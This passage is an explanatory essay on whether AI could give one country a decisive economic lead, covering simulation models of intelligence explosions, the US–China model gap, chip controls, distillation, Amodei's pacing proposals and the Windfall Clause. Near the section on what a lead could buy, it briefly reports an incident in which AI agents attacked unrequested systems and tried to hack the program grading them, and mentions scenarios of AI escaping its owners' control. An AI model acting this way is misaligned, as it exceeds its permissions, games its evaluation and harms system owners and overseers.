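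These shares depend on the range of λx values Sytsma chose, so they can't show how likely an intelligence explosion is. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. About 62 percent of the runs therefore contained an explosion by construction, and all of those runs had to diverge. Sytsma presents the results as showing what could happen under different assumptions.

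About 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without one. Someone who gives an explosion a 10 percent chance and accepts everything else in the model would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years at about 13 percent. Explosions would then account for about three-fifths of such cases, rather than the 96 percent seen across all the runs.

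The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds 4.2 to the rate, that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy, and that rivals can't get access to a quarter of that half. This leaves about 0.5. If rivals lacked access to only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also gives extra growth per year, whereas λx is extra growth for each unit of the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

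Recent evidence makes a self-accelerating phase of AI research look plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Above 1, progress speeds up once AI does all the research. If those returns held and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. AI research is not yet automated enough for this to begin, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

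Faster progress does not by itself make λx positive, because both countries might speed up and the follower might copy much of what the leader discovers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents another model, which treats research and diffusion separately. Each country's own research moves it forward, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month. The leader wins if it stays ahead until it reaches a final milestone, even if diffusion would later have erased its lead.

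### What the follower can do about it

To test whether a follower could respond in time, Sytsma took each run that ended in a hundredfold gap, stopped it when the leader first became five times richer, and changed the model's values to represent a new policy. Under "full-stack denial", the follower makes it harder for the leader to get chips and build data centres, which slows both research and deployment. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

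| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, with an explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against the hardware loop because it weakens several links at once. In the flywheel archetype, strong denial cuts β from 0.9 to 0.63 and μ from 0.1 to 0.07, and lowers λx to −0.26 and λh to −0.23. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the condition become 0.044 and 0.042. The gap still grows, but its growth falls from about 15 percent a year to less than 1 percent.

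Against an explosion, the same policy lowers λx by only 0.06. That makes λx negative only if it started below 0.06, and its starting value can be as high as 0.50. The poor result therefore depends heavily on how large a cut Sytsma thought a government could make. The success rate in the other cases is also uncertain because it comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the explosion cases best. In those cases, strong denial averted about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early, but 11.5 percent if it began at the fivefold mark. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and the strength of denial made a very large difference at the fivefold mark.

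The test favors the follower by assuming that denial costs it nothing and that the leader does not retaliate. In practice, a country with a fifth of its rival's income might have little control over the rival's suppliers. With American chip controls, it is the leader that is trying to hold back the follower.

The success of denial is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which requires that the follower's feasible policies can't restore the balance. If strong denial is feasible, most of the leads built on hardware weren't decisive. Sytsma accepts that a decisive advantage need not be permanent and says competitors can in principle still contest it.

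### How far to trust the model

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Total labour per person is 1 + ηa, where a is the amount of AI at work per person and η is its productivity relative to a human's. In the simulations η goes up to 16, because a machine can work about four times as many hours a week as an employee and might also be four times as efficient. In an appendix, Sytsma allows people and AI to be imperfect substitutes. If people still do half the effective work, 10 percent more AI adds only about 5 percent to total labour, and every loop that runs through deployment weakens.

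An early lead can become permanent even with weaker feedback. Halving β in the flywheel with scarce hardware still leaves 0.045 against 0.02. Work that AI can't do at all would matter more. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical tasks that the economy needs more of, or values more highly, as its output grows. If even one essential task of this kind were impossible for machines at any price, human labour would stay necessary however much computing power became available. The leader's growth would then depend partly on its supply of workers, which Sytsma's model does not treat as a constraint.

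The assumption that feedback never weakens is harder to defend. In the flywheel with scarce hardware, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's squares every four and a half years. A leader that starts 1.5 times as rich becomes 2.25 times as rich, then about 5 times, then about 26 times, and after 18 years more than 650 times. No economy has ever pulled away from another like that, and something would probably slow the divergence. For example, copying might get easier as the follower has more to learn. Sytsma notes that this would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap, and would also reduce the number of cases that diverge at all.

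The loops might also weaken because the leader runs into bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages of computing power, data and human judgment. A λx that begins at 0.3 could then fall below zero within a few years. The lead might still have become very large by then, but it would no longer reinforce itself.

The model also assumes that followers never form alliances and nobody goes to war, even though the typical explosion gives a rival ten years to see that it is falling behind. The AI is assumed to always do what its owners want. If it did not, as in RAND's scenario The AGI Coup, the country that deploys the most AI might have the most to lose. Sytsma says that the results apply only if people keep control.

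### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

An alliance of followers is the first problem for a bolder version of the argument. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. The essay assumes AGI that automates physical as well as mental work, so that a country can turn output into more labour, and labour into more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets bigger:

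Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The formula gives infinite output at a definite date, which comes sooner for economies that start larger. If one bloc starts with 60 percent of the world economy and another with 40 percent, the smaller one will only have tripled when the larger one's output becomes infinite. Real growth would flatten long before that, but the gap could already be huge by then.

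Countries that trade with each other grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had AGI, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. The United States could pass half alone if AI gave it a boost like the one the Industrial Revolution gave Britain, whose share of the world economy rose eightfold.

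No country is self-sufficient, either. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. If the leader cut off trade, it would have to recreate much of this technology itself. But its rivals would suffer too, and a country expecting its economy to double every year might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

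Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American system might teach a German factory to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have them. To prevent this, the United States would have to block sales that make it richer. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this alone, and thinks a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is more likely to. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. The members of a bloc would have to trust each other, because once 51 percent of the world had outgrown the rest, half of that group could try to outgrow the other half.

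Kokotajlo took a stronger view in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's AI advanced at a hundred times the normal pace, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product, by which time it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too weak. Davidson granted that in a very fast explosion, six months could be worth a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. They still disagreed about whether rivals would get comparable AI before the leader had built most of the world's useful machinery.

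That depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can multiply. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical growth to start after the intelligence explosion and be slower. AI would first direct human workers, then run fully automated factories, and eventually use nanotechnology.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other to estimate how fast the economy could grow without human labour. With existing production methods, output could double about once a year. The first doublings would take longer because the United States has few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then about two to double again.

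Binder thinks most physical shortages would slow this growth without stopping it. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy powered by solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could still double roughly every two years. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, the technical series behind the article, was less sure about metals, and estimated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Users would economise as prices rose, but electronics need both metals.

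At one doubling a year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. If the rival then grows at the same rate, the ratio stays at four, and a hundredfold gap would require a head start of more than six and a half years. Fast growth therefore isn't enough for a decisive economic advantage. The leader's growth has to keep accelerating, or the leader has to use its temporary lead to stop others from following. When growth accelerates, the gap widens even if the delay is fixed, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. In the main scenario modelled by Coefficient Giving, an American funder, developing countries that adopt AI late end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay.

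Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country far ahead in technology could claim most of the rest before its rivals caught up. A single company would find it much harder to get that far ahead on Earth. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery and had a monopoly on advanced AI for nine months, it would have to double its machinery every month to exceed the $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

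Even a huge economic lead might not bring control over others. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, objected in an exchange posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that greater wealth doesn't let a country coerce a rival with nuclear weapons. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, a far wider gap than the hundredfold mark in Sytsma's simulations, and the United States still can't impose its will there.

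## How far the American lead over China lasts and what it buys

How long an early lead lasts depends partly on how quickly the follower can copy. The best evidence so far comes from the rivalry between the United States and China in 2025 and 2026. American companies had better models and far more chips, and the US government tried to keep the best of both from China, yet Chinese companies stayed within months of their American rivals. After a breakthrough, however, AI research might move too fast for followers to keep up by copying.

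### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with an index that combines many tests into one score. The index is scaled so that two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, score 130 and 150. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

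These figures are imprecise. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.1. No American model matched that exactly, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. Counting from Gemini overstates the gap, at about seven and a half months, and counting from o3 understates it, at about six and a half. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains this problem and recommends comparing smooth trend lines instead. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi's could have been as high as 147.0, which would have put it ahead of o3 and close to Grok 4, an American model then only four months old.

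The American lead over China seems to have shrunk in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a reasonable estimate of how far China is behind.

But the gap in ability has hardly changed. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored about 145, a gap of about nine points. In 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was eight points. A shorter delay can mean the same gap in ability if the frontier is moving faster, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. Epoch AI had already found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive,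 Dario Amodei, describes a further sharp acceleration since the summer of 2026.

The race looks closer on other measures. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, China has never led. The two indexes also differ on DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025. Stanford found that R1 briefly matched the best American system, while Epoch scored it at 139.3, below OpenAI's o3-mini, which was released the same month and scored 141.0.

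*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year to spring 2026, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though a state newspaper has reason to favor a low figure. A small percentage gap can understate the difference between models that score close to 100 percent. A model that gets 97 percent of questions right is only three points ahead of one that gets 94 percent, but it makes half as many mistakes.

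Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could be as much as nine months. By then, the news was that Chinese companies might lose access to American chips and to the answers of American models.

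### Research, open models and chips

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into what it produces at home and what it gets from the United States. The home-grown part comes from Chinese chips, data and researchers. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from abroad, and the use of American models.

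Published research flows both ways between the United States and China. China now produces 23 percent of the world's AI publications and files about 70 percent of AI patents, according to Stanford's figures. When DeepSeek released R1, it published the training method, so American laboratories could read it. Open-weight models spread capability even faster because a company can start from somebody else's finished model. If the four-month lag holds, any country or criminal group with enough hardware can soon run something close to today's best AI. That could change. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private.

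The American lead is largest in chips. US companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) by Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

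American policy has not consistently protected this lead. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor Washington could control. That same month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The administration expected the sales to earn American companies money and keep China reliant on American technology, without endangering the lead in models. Kahl thinks the sales could instead help Chinese companies spread cheap, slightly weaker AI around the world.

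Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so the companies could use the chips without importing them.

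Washington began to close that loophole on 19 November 2026, when a new rule required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses all such access, according to unnamed insiders cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, may not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027.

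The controls may also push Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. Z.AI says its latest release, GLM-5.4, matches models about three to four times its size. Anthropic counters that finding efficient methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run many experiments. So far, efficiency has kept Chinese companies close to the frontier but has not put them ahead.

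Theft could close the gap much faster, since a stolen model needs no training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats the theft of American models and algorithms as one way China could keep up. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a lead in AGI would not be permanent.

### How much does distillation explain?

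Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and coding tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer benefits from the other company's costly research without seeing its files. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models.

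On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere distil models and the practice is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones, and creating fake accounts to get around those terms is harder to defend.

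Nobody has worked out how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also gave other explanations, including efficiency. *America First*, an essay on slowing AI development, gives only one independent researcher's rough estimate of how much each factor contributes.

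The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence that distillation matters. Z.AI missed its planned November release, and a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. A single anonymous account of one delay can't show how much the safeguards contributed. Distillation alone also can't put a company in the lead, because it copies a model that already exists. To take the lead, Chinese companies would need to add a good deal of their own work.

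### What a lead could buy

Anthropic thinks the United States could extend its lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028 if it stopped both distillation and the smuggling of computing power. China would then not match the abilities of 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic sells American models, so it would profit from the policies it recommends, but their effect on national power is still worth examining.

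*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes (CNAS, 2026), offers a way to answer this question. It describes five mechanisms, and economic growth is the most familiar. AGI could design better chips, medicines and materials and help run the factories that make them. The gains would still depend on ordinary investment, since a better battery design adds little to an economy until someone builds a plant to produce it.

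AGI could also give a country influence over what people elsewhere read and believe. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies run cheap models in data centres across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence over those markets. Beijing also fears being the target of such influence. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that hostile forces could use AI to create political rumours and fake video on a massive scale.

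New military capabilities are the third mechanism. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find security flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Defenders can also use this capability. With the model's help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

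A country could lose power if it loses control of its AI. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them, though they did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The country that built the most capable agents might be the first victim, and its rivals might suffer too.

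The last mechanism is politics. If AGI put millions of people out of work, a government might face unrest at home and have less money and attention for its allies. A rival that handled the change better could gain power even with weaker AI. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society, in addition to its advice on chips and intelligence.

### Adoption and the many layers of AI

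Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting a technology widely has mattered more than developing it first. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which are useful in almost every industry. Contrary to a common view, he thinks countries more often become the leading power by spreading such a technology through their whole economy than by dominating a new industry. Spreading it, he argues, takes decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers.

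In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to American industry's wide use of machine tools and its many mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses adopting computers more widely.

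The theory doesn't clearly favour either country. China is strong in manufacturing, installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate by Stanford's count, and the government's "AI+" programme promotes AI across the economy. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

AGI could weaken the historical pattern of slow adoption. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and train workers, and AGI might do much of that work itself. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new AI capability in weeks. That seems plausible for finding software flaws, which needs only computers, but much less plausible for drones or power stations, which have to be built.

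Kahl doubts there is a single race to win. The United States leads in the most advanced models and in computing power, but China could lead in putting AI into robots, vehicles and factories, and its cheaper technology could become the standard in much of the world. For many everyday jobs, such as translation or routine coding, Kahl thinks the best models from the two countries are already almost equally good. The most likely result is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different layers of AI. Each would depend on the other's stronger layers, so a lead in models alone would not give the United States control over China.

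### Amodei's case for keeping the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues mainly for slowing AI development. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating limits among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because if they slowed more, China could pull ahead and use AI to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

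On Epoch's figures, the American lead over China is about four to seven months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but gaining that time would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China too. This helps explain why, in his essay about slowing down, he also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

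The United States may have more time than the gap suggests. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and less to steal, so they slow down too. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore want to know how large the gap would be during a slowdown. Suppose Chinese companies could advance only half as fast without new American technology. They would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap, and American companies could stop for that long without falling behind.

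The strongest reason for guarding the lead is that self-improving AI might make a lost lead impossible to recover, because the gap would keep widening by itself, as in Sytsma's intelligence explosions. A Council on Foreign Relations article even predicts that self-improvement will shorten the time between innovations from months to "literally seconds".

That figure is hard to believe for the whole process, because only some of the cycles Ord describes are that short. The argument also assumes the follower cannot use the leader's AI. In another part of Anthropic's paper, Chinese laboratories close the gap partly by using American models in their own research. To prevent this, American companies would have to withhold their best systems from many customers and give up the revenue.

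Falling behind would be less dangerous for the United States than for China. If a Chinese company took the lead tomorrow, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power as China with which to catch up. Anthropic argues that computing power matters more than anything else in this competition. If that is right, the United States could probably recover from a brief Chinese lead in models. A lasting Chinese lead would be more likely if China also caught up in chips, or if progress became so fast that the United States could not make up a gap of a few weeks.

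### Bauschard's reply

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks he skips most of the steps between a Chinese lead and Chinese domination. A country could be ahead in cyberattacks, robotics, scientific research or the use of AI in schools and hospitals without being ahead in all of them. To judge a lead, a government would have to know what it allows the leading side to do, whether the other side can defend itself, and whether the advantage will outlast the next model release.

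A good model can help design and fly drones, but an army also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units. Bauschard accepts that some leads would be dangerous even without these. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure through software that American systems couldn't defend. The danger would come from that specific gap in cyber capability, not from China's place in a general ranking.

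Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that governments will keep control of it. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and discusses military domination as a possible result if they kept it. The objection works better against the idea that an American lead would be safe, because American companies could lose control too.

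The most important objection is that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a preventive attack, as in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario. Beijing might believe it would soon be too late to act, and so move against Taiwan or American AI projects.

Others questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar accusation in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). China's commerce ministry saw the essay as proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony", although Amodei was writing for himself, not the government. Commercial motives are a reason to want independent measurements of both the American lead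 and the danger, but they don't make the argument wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. He still wanted Washington to cooperate with China on safety while maintaining export controls. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, had objected to that combination in September because it asks China to cooperate with a country that is openly trying to increase its lead.

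### Is China racing to AGI?

CNAS examined China's approach to AGI from four perspectives and found it mixed and still changing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Much of the American debate nevertheless assumes that China wants AGI as badly as American companies do.

The government's spending and policies fit that description. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and its leaders want faster development and less reliance on foreign technology. But the "AI+" programme is about using AI throughout the economy, and Anthropic notes that Beijing gives high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. A country can want all of this without trying to be the first to build AGI. According to Stanford's 2026 report, private investors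 put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, but these figures leave out state money, so they reflect investors' choices more than Beijing's intentions.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. These goals will matter much more if Beijing backs them than if it directs scarce chips towards factories and public services.

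American policy could influence that decision. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher, argued in response to Amodei that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing if the United States reaches superintelligence, but it might start sooner. If American leaders keep saying that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world, China has a reason to race even if it had other plans for AI.

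## The Windfall Clause and who would receive the gains

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Companies would sign before any of them had won the AI race, which would make losing it less frightening. The name comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe explains that Oxford colleagues had liked the idea for a while but left it alone, mainly because they were unsure whether directors' duties to shareholders allowed it.

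O'Keefe and colleagues use "windfall" to mean annual profits of roughly 1 percent or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. This is narrower than the windfall in RAND's The New '90s, where much of the gain comes as faster growth and military strength.

### What a company would owe

The illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits in its bracket. World output will pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table applies the schedule to a company that earns 2 percent of that, or $2.56 trillion, before tax.

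| Profits as a share of world output | In dollars today | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% | $128 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% | $1,152 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 1 to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% | $1,280 billion | $256 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12.8 trillion | 50% | $0 | $0 |

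The company would owe about $267.5 billion, a little over 10 percent of its profits. Divided equally, that is about $32 a year for each person on Earth. A company earning a fifth of world output would owe about $8.7 trillion, or roughly $1,050 per person.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and they found no company in history that had reached 1 percent. They included the small payments in the second bracket partly for legal reasons, because a company that has already paid will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. The payments would also give whoever distributes the money practice while the sums are small.

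### Why a company might sign

A company that signs early gets the benefits immediately and may never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to gain goodwill from customers and to find it easier to recruit researchers who care about the effects of their work. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one.

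Promising to share its profits could also protect a company from governments. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and worried about criticism or nationalisation as a result. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made. An AI company that had made its promise in advance would be in a better position, because foreign governments that expected to benefit would have a reason to leave it alone.

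Signing a windfall clause could also make the race to AGI safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to an existing model in which companies trade safety for speed. Because the winner would have to share its profits, each company has less to gain from neglecting safety. When no company has a clear lead, the right clause can in theory guarantee full safety and still raise every company's expected payoff, because a disaster becomes less likely.

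The cost of signing depends on how likely and how distant the windfall is. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounting future costs at 10 percent a year, they valued the promise in 2019 at only about $650 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

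That estimate now looks much too low for a leading AI company. If the same payments began in ten years instead of 41, the promise would cost about $17 billion, or $170 billion for a company with a 10 percent chance of winning. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their chances of winning improved.

### Could the promise bind?

The legal case also depends on the windfall being unlikely. More major American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, and its courts let directors give money away if they reasonably believe the company will benefit. The courts look to the tax code for guidance on what is reasonable, and it lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of taxable income. A very large windfall payment would exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost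 on the day the company signs, which is lower the less likely a windfall is.

*The Windfall Clause* compares the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion. The options would have been absurd pay if the directors had known what the shares would be worth, but they were reasonable when granted.

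American courts often enforce promises to charities even if the charity gave nothing in return. Some states, including California and New York, also require someone to have acted on the promise, for example by setting up an organisation to distribute the money. If a shareholder sued to stop the payments, O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would protect the recipients' contract, but they admit that a judge might depart from precedent for such an unusual agreement.

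English law may be less helpful. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, points out that English courts generally value a loss at the date of the breach and ignore losses that were only "remote speculation". If a company broke its promise shortly before a windfall, a sceptical judge might therefore award very little. The promise is lawful in Delaware because a windfall is improbable, but that same improbability could make it nearly worthless under English law. A company might then find it cheaper to break the contract and pay damages than to keep it.

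The student suggests, among other remedies, letting a panel of experts set the damages and having the company promise shares instead of cash. English judges are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, such as a special class of shares, than to order it to keep paying money.

### Powerful companies and hidden profits

The AI researcher Jan Leike doubted that any contract could hold up against a company with trillions of dollars at stake. In a 2020 critique published in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits spending up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the people who drafted the clause had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike looked for precedents and found none close to that ratio. Even in the "McLibel" case, where two nearly penniless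 campaigners defended themselves against McDonald's, the ratio was below a thousand to one.

Leike said these numbers were made up, and they overstate a company's incentive to escape the clause. Under the illustrative schedule, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion at today's level of world output, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. It could still outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one. A reader replied that spending more on lawyers has diminishing returns, because the outcome also depends on the evidence and the judge. That is true of an honest court, but O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about bribes and threats. They suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. Even with these measures,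 the clause would fail if the rule of law broke down.

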